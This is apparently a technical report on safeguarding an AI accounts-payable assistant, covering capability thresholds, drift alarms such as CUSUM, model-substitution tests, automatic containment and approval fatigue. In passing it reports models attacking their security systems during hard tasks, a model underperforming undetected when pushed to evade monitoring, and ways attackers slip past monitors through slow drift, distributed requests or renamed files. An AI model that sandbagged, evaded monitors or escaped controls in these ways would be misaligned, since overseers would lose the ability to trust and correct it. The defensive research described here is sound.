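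The published scores had not risen much. GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on one test and scored 90% on a test of consistency, up from 87%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for the High level. An alert can therefore follow a small gain that crosses a threshold but not a much larger gain within one level.

The public announcement was worded less carefully than the system card. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'". On the same day, OpenAI began a pilot that made access to the riskier uses depend on a customer's identity and trustworthiness (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026).

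OpenAI gave more warning of the move to Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and many of those jobs were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

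OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later but restricted it to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. It planned to give the advanced functions first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. By then it had also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that each model must pass a safety review before the next stage of development or release.

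These limits would only partly help the accounts department. They make it harder to use Astra to attack software, but an assistant that corrects an email address and then sends a supplier a link appears to be doing ordinary office work.

### One name, several levels of ability

A company can also miss an increase in ability because the model's name hasn't changed. In May 2026, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete, in 3 of 10 attempts.

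With only ten attempts, a rise from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). The second simulation makes it more likely that the improvement is real, and AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change AISI's estimates. The comparison is between two versions that a tester received, so it isn't evidence that customers' assistants changed without notice.

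A model's ability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Mythos Preview completed more steps when AISI let it process more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and AISI expects it would have improved further with more. A company that raises its assistant's token limit may therefore make the assistant more able without changing the model or the rules.

The same model name can also cover different behaviour for different customers. OpenAI measured some of Astra's published cyber scores with the access it gives approved defenders, not the default settings. It also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk. ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model* (2026), a brief summary on a security-news site, reports that OpenAI sends high-risk requests for that model to the weaker GPT-5.2. If so, a customer can request one model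 and get an answer from another. The scores of older models can change too. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released.

### Testing a new version before trusting it

A company can control these changes by fixing the model version. If the provider offers dated versions, the company should request one by its full name and treat any other version as a change that needs approval. This works only if the provider, and any relay, delivers the version requested. The company would have to monitor the model's outputs to detect an unannounced switch.

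Staying on an old version has security drawbacks. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476. Attackers can also use newer models to look for flaws in the company's tools, even if the company stays on an old one.

Before switching, the company should read the new model's system card to learn how the model behaves as well as how able it is. OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more able model, never did. However, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to the model's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

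The developer can't test the company's own rules. The new model has to produce the proposals for the tests, because the policy check hasn't changed and would return the same answers to the old list of hostile calls. The accounts department could run four tests on a copy of its payment system that holds no real money.

| What the company tries | When the new version passes |
|---|---|
| Give the assistant its usual tools and tell it to get $5,000 to an account outside the vendor register | No money reaches the account in any run |
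| Have it write explanations for false invoices above $10,000, and mix them with genuine ones for clerks to review | Clerks approve no more false invoices than they did with the old version |
| Give it last month's invoices | It proposes the correct payments and reports denials to a clerk |
| Stop it halfway through a payment | The ledger is correct, and the assistant doesn't pay twice when it restarts |

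The last test matters because OpenAI monitors Astra and may stop a task when it detects possible unauthorised behaviour. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but an assistant that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface stops without that option.

In the first test, a refusal shouldn't count as a pass. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes at the task so that they don't make the model look less able. Refusals can also fail. Astra didn't refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its refusals. Even a pass without refusals is weaker evidence than a failure, because a model may perform below its ability. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

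Until the new version passes, it should have no more authority than the old one, and preferably less. If the company lowered the cap on automatic payments from $40,000 to $10,000 during the trial, the harm bound for a 63-hour weekend would fall from $120,000 to $30,000, but clerks would have to approve more payments. The company should also avoid raising a limit and changing the model in the same week, since it would struggle to tell which change had caused a problem.

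### Where thresholds give no warning

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that create "new risks of severe harm", and a $40,000 fraud is far less severe. Its categories are biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model could therefore become much better at persuading clerks without reaching a new level in the framework. Google DeepMind's policy does include harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison, but its thresholds also concern severe harm.

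Once a model gets the maximum score on a test, the test also can't show whether a successor is more able. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable and measurable, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench from 20 recently disclosed flaws because it was concerned that Astra might have seen the original problems in training.

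Finally, the notice may come too late to act on before release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex's High designation on the day it released the model. Outsiders learned that Astra might be Critical 27 days before its release, but OpenAI confirmed this only two days before release and was still correcting results in the system card on 22 September, 19 days after release. A yearly review would also be too slow. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing about sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. A company should therefore retest whenever the model version changes, whether or not the developer has announced a new level.

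## Regime-shift alerts: detecting a change in behaviour

A company can retest its assistant whenever someone announces a new model version, but some changes are not announced. A relay can swap the model, a supplier can alter a tool without changing its schema, and a poisoned invoice can change the assistant's behaviour without changing any software. In these cases, the assistant's behaviour may be the only evidence that something is wrong. A regime-shift alert compares the assistant's current behaviour with a baseline, a record of how it normally behaves.

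### What to watch

AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends choosing measurements separately for each assistant. It might be useful to count the emails a customer-support assistant sends, or the commands a coding assistant runs. For the accounts assistant, the company could get most of the measurements it needs from the logs of the policy check and the tools.

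| What to count | A change that might mean a compromise | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | More of them, because the assistant is trying vendors that aren't on the list | Propose only permitted payments |
| Tools used | More edits to suppliers' contact details | Use only the payment tool |
| Recipients | More payments to one vendor | Spread payments over several vendors |
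| Amounts | Many just under $10,000 | Copy the usual mix of amounts |
| Order of steps | Payments with no look-up of the delivery record | Look up the record first |

An attacker can avoid any one of these fairly easily, but to avoid all five, they must behave much like the normal assistant, which limits how fast they can take money.

With only 40 recommendations a day, comparing each day's figures with the baseline won't work well. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) ran several common detectors for 30 days on data that hadn't changed. One of them, the population stability index, raised an alarm nearly every day when it had fewer than 200 samples. The company would do better to carry evidence over from one day to the next.

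### The cumulative-sum test

E. S. Page published a way of doing this in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. The company chooses a normal denial rate, p₀, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, p₁. The test then keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes after every recommendation:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln(P₁(x) / P₀(x)))

Here x is the latest result (denied or not), and P₁(x) and P₀(x) are its probabilities under the higher rate and the normal rate. When S reaches a threshold h, the program sends an alert.

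Suppose p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 5%. A denial adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61, to the score. Any other recommendation subtracts ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041, so about 39 of them cancel one denial. Because the score can't fall below zero, a year with few denials can't push it so low that a later attack takes longer to detect.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains how he made this trade-off precise in 1971. He set a minimum mean time between false alarms, then looked for the test with the shortest average delay in the worst case. Page's test turned out to be nearly optimal, and *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) reports that Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

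Lorden also showed that a threshold of ln γ is enough to guarantee at least γ observations between false alarms on average, as *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes. The average delay is then roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D, where D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two rates look in the data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition that each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the test needs ln γ units before it can stop.

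### Forty recommendations a day

Suppose the accounts assistant makes 40 recommendations a day, and the company wants an average of at least 10,000 recommendations (250 days) between false alarms. The threshold is then ln(10,000), or about 9.2. The table gives the delay for a rise to 5% and a rise to 30%, with the test tuned to each rise. The last two rows apply the cap of $40,000 in any 24 hours, which allows up to $40,000 for each day or part of a day.

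| | Denials rise from 1% to 5% | Denials rise from 1% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per recommendation, D | 0.0413 | 0.778 |
| Average delay | 223 recommendations (5.6 days) | 12 recommendations (about 7 hours) |
| Most that can leave before the alert | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| Most that can leave if someone responds 63 hours later | $360,000 | $120,000 |

In the second case, the test detects the attack in an afternoon, but two-thirds of the possible loss occurs during the weekend that passes before anyone reads the alert. An automatic response would therefore help much more than a better test.

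The company can't know in advance how large the rise will be, so it makes sense to tune the test to the smallest rise that matters. A test tuned to 5% would still detect a rise to 30% after about 20 recommendations, but a test tuned to 30% could miss a rise to 5% for a very long time, because at that rate its score falls on average.

The loss could also exceed $240,000, because that figure is based on the average delay. In the 5% case the delay's standard deviation is about 130 recommendations, so a nine-day delay, with losses of up to $360,000, wouldn't be unusual.

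The false-alarm guarantee, however, is very cautious. With denials this rare, a standard approximation puts the real average at roughly 800,000 recommendations between false alarms, or more than 50 years. Halving the threshold to 4.6 would halve the average delay and still give a false alarm only about once every 200 days. These figures assume that the recommendations are independent of one another, which is often untrue in an accounts office. If a supplier changes its name and then sends six invoices, six denials in a row will take the score from zero past the 9.2 threshold. The company should therefore check the figures by running the test on its own records. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it, which is more realistic but harder to set up.

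### Theft that causes no denials

A compromised assistant that stays within the rules causes no extra denials, so a test of the denial rate never detects it. An attacker who can collect payments through an approved vendor could take the full $40,000 a day this way.

The company can run the same test on amounts. If 2% of recommendations are normally for more than $9,000 and the attack raises this to 10%, the average delay is about 109 recommendations, or 2.7 days, and the bound is $120,000. The attacker could respond by making more payments of smaller amounts, which a count of payments per vendor might catch. But each added test also adds false alarms. Five tests, each with a false-alarm guarantee of 10,000 recommendations, have a combined guarantee of only about 2,000, or 50 days.

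### Goal-specific baselines and early warnings

An assistant that pays invoices in the morning and answers suppliers' questions in the afternoon has two normal patterns of behaviour, and their average would describe neither. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at the bank Barclays, therefore keeps a separate baseline for each goal. The baseline records how often the assistant uses each tool and the order of its steps. MI9 compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the current goal, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for counts and the Mann–Whitney test for quantities such as response times. If the assistant declares a new goal, MI9 adopts a new baseline only when the behaviour fits that goal. Otherwise, a compromised assistant could disguise any change in behaviour by declaring a different goal.

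Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. This is weak evidence about behavioural baselines in particular, because the figure covers the whole framework, which also checks permissions and sequences of steps. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so the test involved no real assistant. The false-positive rate of 0.0121% is the share of detections that were wrong, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would set off an alert. MI9 blocked about 58% of attempts while they were happening, so detection didn't always prevent harm. The framework excludes compromise through the supply chain, so a dishonest relay is outside its scope.

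Some monitors are designed to raise an alarm before anything goes wrong. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2026) reduces an agent's situation to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then uses past runs to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current situation. During a task, the program calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a set level. For the accounts assistant, the situation "supplier's email address changed today, update link sent" could trigger an intervention before the next payment.

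In tests with a simulated household robot, the unmonitored agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. With the strictest setting, which halted the agent, it behaved unsafely in 2.6% of runs but completed only 10.4% of tasks. When the program warned the agent and let it plan again, it behaved unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of tasks. In a driving simulator, the setting that raised no false alarms gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation. Stricter settings gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but raised false alarms in 75% or 100% of the safe scenarios.

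Wang and Wei built each model from only 30 runs, but by their own analysis, a model for the household tasks needs at least 530 to carry a formal guarantee. The probabilities also come from runs of a normal assistant, so they may not hold for a compromised one, which may take quite different next steps from the same situation.

### Slow drift and baselines that move

Normal behaviour changes as the company gains suppliers and prices rise, so a baseline that is never updated will eventually produce constant false alarms. The usual remedy is to update it from recent data, but if an attacker changes the assistant's behaviour slowly enough, the changed behaviour can become part of the baseline.

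Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that answered each other's questions and remembered the answers, some of which changed over time. At each step, a program reduced the group's answers to a single number and raised an alarm when that number moved too many standard deviations from its average. The ordinary spread of new information set off repeated alarms when the baseline was fixed, but those alarms mostly stopped when the baseline was drawn from the latest 200 steps.

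The team then made one agent give a false answer in up to 75% of its replies. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the adaptive chart detected the change clearly. When the agent took 800 steps, the chart's limits followed the group's behaviour and it mostly raised no alert, while the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed low. In 100 repeated simulations that used a simple formula in place of the language model, the slow attack was almost indistinguishable from no attack at the least sensitive setting.

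A sudden change can also be missed if nobody acts in time. Helm and colleagues prove that once the window contains only data from after the change, the alarm rate returns to its normal level. CUSUM has the same weakness if the company keeps recalculating its baseline from recent data. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow attacker, but they have proved this only for adaptive charts under simplifying assumptions.

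A company can still make slow attacks less rewarding. It could compare the assistant's behaviour with last month's in one test, and in another with a baseline that changes only when a person approves it. The second test would give more false alarms, but it would ensure that someone reviews the accumulated drift a few times a year.

The worst case is a baseline collected after the compromise has begun, because the monitor will then treat the attack as normal and may raise an alarm when the attack stops. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a harmless version of this problem. The models' reasoning got worse from the first turn of a conversation, so the baseline already included the decline. The study also applied monitoring rules developed on one model, unchanged, to two others. CUSUM detected the deliberate drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one of these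 models and in 1 of 18 with the other.

For the accounts assistant, a safer baseline would come from payments that clerks made before the company had an assistant, or from a test run on invoices that someone has checked. The baseline also needs enough data. Five denials in 500 recommendations is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If it were 2%, a test built for 1% would give false alarms every few months instead of every few decades.

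### One attack spread over many accounts

If an attacker sends one false invoice to each of thirty companies, each company's assistant makes one slightly odd payment, and no company has enough evidence for an alert. Only a provider that serves all thirty could see the pattern.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of this kind and a defence against it (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, May 2026). In the attack, a model split a hacking task into pieces that looked like ordinary engineering and gave each to a separate assistant. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. The new monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the evidence together and decides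 whether to refuse the request.

The new monitor did moderately better than the single-conversation monitor. When the team hid each attack among 100 times as many harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and the single-conversation monitor caught 55%, with each refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. For an attack made up of 272 conversations, that rate means interrupting about 400 harmless ones. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% of attacks but interrupted nearly 1,200 harmless conversations.

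Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that renaming files could split one attack across several groups and delay the review, so the team changed the design. Because a language model makes the final decision, such a monitor can't replace a policy check.

### Legitimate releases that look like attacks

A new model version can change the order of an assistant's steps, its choice of tools and its denial rate all at once. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes suspending the assistant, discarding the old baseline and building a new one from fresh tests whenever the provider releases a new version.

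Their baseline must cover the assistant's range of tasks, be consistent, and include enough samples (500 for the riskiest assistants), and people must have reviewed at least 10% of those samples. A company that has locked its model version can choose when to establish the baseline, and can keep clerks available to make payments in the meantime.

Narayanan and Nagaraj also distinguish a small deviation, which sends the case to a reviewer, from a large or lasting one, which takes the assistant offline. They found that a common way of setting the threshold, splitting the baseline data in half and comparing the halves, caused many false alarms. Among the riskiest assistants, it wrongly flagged about 90% of those behaving normally. Matching the sample sizes to those used in live monitoring removed the problem. They tested this only on artificial data, without running any language model.

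An attacker can time a theft to coincide with a release, so that staff blame the new version for the odd payments. Staff can check this by giving the old version the same invoices on a copy of the system. If it proposes the same payments, the release is probably not the cause, and someone should read the invoices.

### A different model behind the same name

A provider may substitute a cheaper model, or send requests elsewhere when its servers are busy, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. It can also alter the same model by training it further, storing its weights less precisely or changing its hidden instructions, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Any of these changes may affect how the assistant handles injected text long before they affect its payments, so it helps to test the model directly.

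The cheapest method needs an interface that reports the probability of each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes repeatedly requesting a single token and testing whether the average log probabilities have changed. This detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it compares the model only with its own past, so it would not detect a relay that had supplied a substitute model from the start.

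If the interface returns only text, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. Honest providers complicate the test because they use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. The test works in three steps:

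1. It runs the genuine model locally and scores how surprising each response would be if that model had written it.
2. It finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the differences caused by honest settings.
3. It counts the responses that are still very surprising and compares the count with a limit taken from the genuine model under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

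With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. When a substitute produced 10% of responses, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. The study also adapted two earlier tests for comparison, including the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Neither ever detected a 10% substitution in the settings where the study compared them.

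The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. The test never detected it at 10% in one combination, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A company that ran the test every day could get about two false alarms a month from the worst of the honest services. It should therefore treat one positive result as a reason to test again.

The method requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. For those, a company can compare a relay's answers with the official service's, but it has no independent copy to check the official service against. Random sampling also assumes that the provider substitutes at random. A relay that interfered only with requests containing payment details would probably pass every test made of ordinary questions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses secure hardware that could prove which model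 produced an answer, but providers would have to adopt it.

### Responses decided in advance

Much of the loss can occur after the alert, so a program should take the first step without waiting for a person. It can follow fixed rules, as the policy check does. The company decides beforehand which score leads to which restriction, and the assistant cannot lift the restriction.

Wang and colleagues describe four levels of restriction: watching the assistant more closely and having people confirm risky decisions; letting it finish its current task but not plan another; taking away some of its tools; or moving it to an isolated copy where its actions have no real effect. They warn against stopping an assistant abruptly because that can leave work half done. The accounts department could use a simpler version of these levels.

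| What triggers the response | What the program does at once | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The denial score reaches 4.6 | Lowers the cap on automatic payments from $40,000 to $10,000 | The finance controller |
| The denial score reaches 9.2 | Puts the assistant in read-only mode, so that it can read invoices but not pay them | The finance controller, after reviewing recent payments |
| The bank reports a payment that the policy check never approved | Saves the logs and the assistant's memory, then revokes its bank credential | Two people together |

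In the first row, the precaution causes little disruption, because a false alarm happens only about every 200 days and just has clerks approve more payments for a while. If denials rise to 5%, the score reaches 4.6 after about 2.8 days on average and 9.2 after another 2.8. At most $150,000 can then leave before read-only mode begins, compared with $240,000 under the original cap.

The third row needs a stronger response because a payment without approval means something has bypassed the check. Lowering the cap or switching to read-only mode would have no effect if the check enforces both. AWS recommends saving the evidence before revoking access, and warns that stopping the program without revoking its credentials lets someone restart it with the same permissions. It also recommends requiring more than one person to restore an assistant, and testing the whole procedure every quarter.

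An outsider can abuse automatic responses too. Anyone who can send the company invoices could cause a run of denials and push the assistant into read-only mode. That is much better than losing $240,000, but it could still delay payments to every supplier, so clerks need to be able to pay through the bank's website while the assistant is restricted.

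## Measured costs in delay and in users' attention

A program can compare a payment with the rules in well under a thousandth of a second. A clerk who has to approve the payment may need several minutes, and may have stopped reading the requests by the thirtieth one of the day. Policy checks therefore take up time and attention mainly when people have to answer questions.

### Milliseconds per check

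Published timings range from a few microseconds (millionths of a second) to 174 milliseconds, largely because they cover different amounts of work. The shortest cover only the evaluation of rules. *Cedar* (2024) compares its language for writing access rules with Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent rule engine. The team kept all the rules and data in memory and timed 100,000 random requests for each size of data set. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, timed ASU, a gateway that holds a tool call until somebody approves it. The timings for the Open Agent Passport (OAP) and *SchemaCaps* include more of the surrounding software.

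| Step | Typical time | Slow cases | 50 calls at the typical time | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cedar*, one decision | 4–11 µs | 99% take under 20 µs | Under 1 ms | Evaluating the rules, with everything in memory |
| Rego in the same tests, one decision | 76–676 µs | 1% take over 1.9 ms with the most data | 4–34 ms | The same, for a document-sharing example |
| *SchemaCaps*, ordinary call | 0.47 ms | 0.56 ms in the slowest of five runs | 0.02 s | Comparing the arguments with the approved schema and the policy |
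| ASU, call that needs approval | 3.5 ms | – | 0.18 s | The gateway's own work, without the network or the person's time |
| *SchemaCaps*, changed tool | 22 ms | 1% take over 2.6 s; the worst took 10.5 s | Once per change | Deciding whether the approval still applies |
| OAP, cloud service | 53 ms | 99% take under 77 ms | 2.65 s | Finding the passport, evaluating the rules and signing the record, but not the client's network trip |
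| OAP, local | 174 ms | 1% take over 358 ms | 8.7 s | The same decision on the user's machine, with no network |
| Screening by a language model | 50–200 ms | – | 2.5–10 s | Uchibeke's estimate, with no measurement behind it |

Evaluating the rules takes only about 15 of the cloud service's 53 milliseconds. Looking up the passport takes about 20, signing the decision 10 and handling the connection 8. The service writes its log afterwards, so logging adds no delay. The local version is slower, which Uchibeke attributes to the overhead of running a separate Python process. A local check that stayed running would avoid much of this overhead, as the *SchemaCaps* proxy does.

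Whether a delay of 2.65 seconds matters depends on the task. Uchibeke says a tool call usually takes between 200 milliseconds and several seconds. Fifty calls of 200 milliseconds take 10 seconds, so the cloud check would add about a quarter to that time. If each call took 2 seconds, the check would add less than 3%. For the accounts assistant, which makes 40 recommendations a day, it would add about 2 seconds a day.

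Rego's slower results came from rules that follow chains of membership, such as a user in a group inside another group. The accounts policy doesn't need such chains. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Performance* gives a typical time limit of about 1 millisecond for demanding uses, and describes a restricted part of Rego in which adding rules barely changes how long a check takes. A company could probably write the invoice rules within that part.

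A check that uses a language model takes longer, but its designers can avoid running the full model on every call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, that first produces a single yes-or-no token and reasons at length only if the token is "yes". In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, which would then go through the slower second stage. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier.

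Comparing versions takes longer than checking a call, but a company does it much less often. In *Cedar*'s tests, proving that two sets of rules allow the same requests, or finding a request they treat differently, took a median of 45 to 134 milliseconds. *SchemaCaps* needs up to 10.5 seconds for an awkward schema, and because its prototype does one thing at a time, other calls wait until it has finished. A correction to the rule, made after these timings, may slow some decisions. An application that stops waiting after five seconds has to treat the missing answer as a denial; otherwise a server could get a dangerous update through by making its schema hard to analyse.

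### Caching and outages

*SchemaCaps* caches the results of its search for counterexamples under a hash of the two schemas it compared, so the program doesn't have to repeat the search for the same pair. This is safe because the program runs the search again if either schema changes.

Payment checks are harder to cache because the result depends on more than the call. The program could cache the fact that Northfield Paper is on the vendor list for a few minutes, but not the fact that a $7,200 payment fits under the cap, because another payment may have gone out since. Caching the vendor list still carries some risk. If the finance controller removed a vendor at 14:00, a five-minute cache could let payments to that vendor continue until 14:05, up to what was left of the $40,000 cap. A cached passport carries a similar risk after someone suspends the assistant. The company can avoid this by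 clearing the cache whenever anyone removes a permission.

A system that checks calls also needs a rule for when the check is unavailable. The default in the OAP specification is to deny every call. Another setting allows them all, which Uchibeke intends for development and migration, and the log records that someone has chosen it.

If the accounts assistant works an eight-hour day, a one-hour outage under the "deny" setting delays about five invoices. Under the "allow" setting, nothing enforces the vendor list, the $50,000 limit or the daily cap during that hour, so the only limit on the loss is the account balance. An attacker might cause the outage by flooding the service with requests. Payments should therefore stop during an outage. The assistant can keep reading invoices as long as the reading tool can't send anything out of the company.

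An unattended assistant needs a similar rule for repeated denials. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops and asks the user when its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no user to ask, it ends the process.

### How often people approve

Phone and browser makers dealt with this problem before AI assistants existed. *Android Permissions* (Felt and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

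People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but through 70% of Chrome's warnings about problems with a site's secure connection. The design of a warning and what prompts it evidently make a large difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with programming assistants, also cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often it appears.

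Programming assistants now provide the best data on approvals because they ask for permission so often. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of the users who rejected plans presumably wanted a different approach rather than seeing a danger, but people clearly read plans more closely.

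One reason may be that a plan gives users more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that products give users the most information about plans and file edits. The products usually show only one line of raw code for individual commands, which account for most requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

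That study examined 290 reports of assistants damaging users' files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effect clear. Some cases fall into both groups. Because the study covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes it.

Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the assistant run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users approve everything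 automatically in about 20% of sessions and that the share grows with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the assistant more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes, so some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep clicking "allow" because they are tired or have a deadline. A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to stop asking. If the accounts software raised the automatic limit after a clerk had approved fifty payments in a row, it would give the assistant more authority just when the clerk was most likely to have stopped reading.

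A sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts without relying on anyone's habits. It is a restricted area where the operating system controls which files a program can change and which servers it can reach. The assistant can run commands freely inside it, and the software prompts the user only when a command needs something outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, so a session with 50 prompts would have about 8. The $40,000 cap works similarly for the accounts assistant, letting small payments through within a limit that the assistant can't change.

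### Whether people notice a harmful request

In the largest test of whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

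The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who reach 50 prompts may also work differently from those who don't. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and they might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. Anthropic sells the classifier and published these results to explain why it was making automatic approval the default.

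The testers added little to the classifier's protection. They refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it allowed. Combining the two would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

A language model still can't provide the guarantee that a fixed rule can. In an earlier test, Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the assistant to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to have its history overwritten.

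These results matter for the accounts department because the harm bound leaves out payments that clerks approve. Suppose clerks caught 13.6% of false invoices, as the testers did with dangerous commands, and each decision was independent. An attacker would get an average of 6.4 invoices approved before the first refusal, worth about $318,000 at $50,000 each. If tired clerks caught only 5%, the average would be 19 invoices, worth $950,000. Clerks who check invoices against purchase orders should do much better than this, but nobody has run the same experiment on them.

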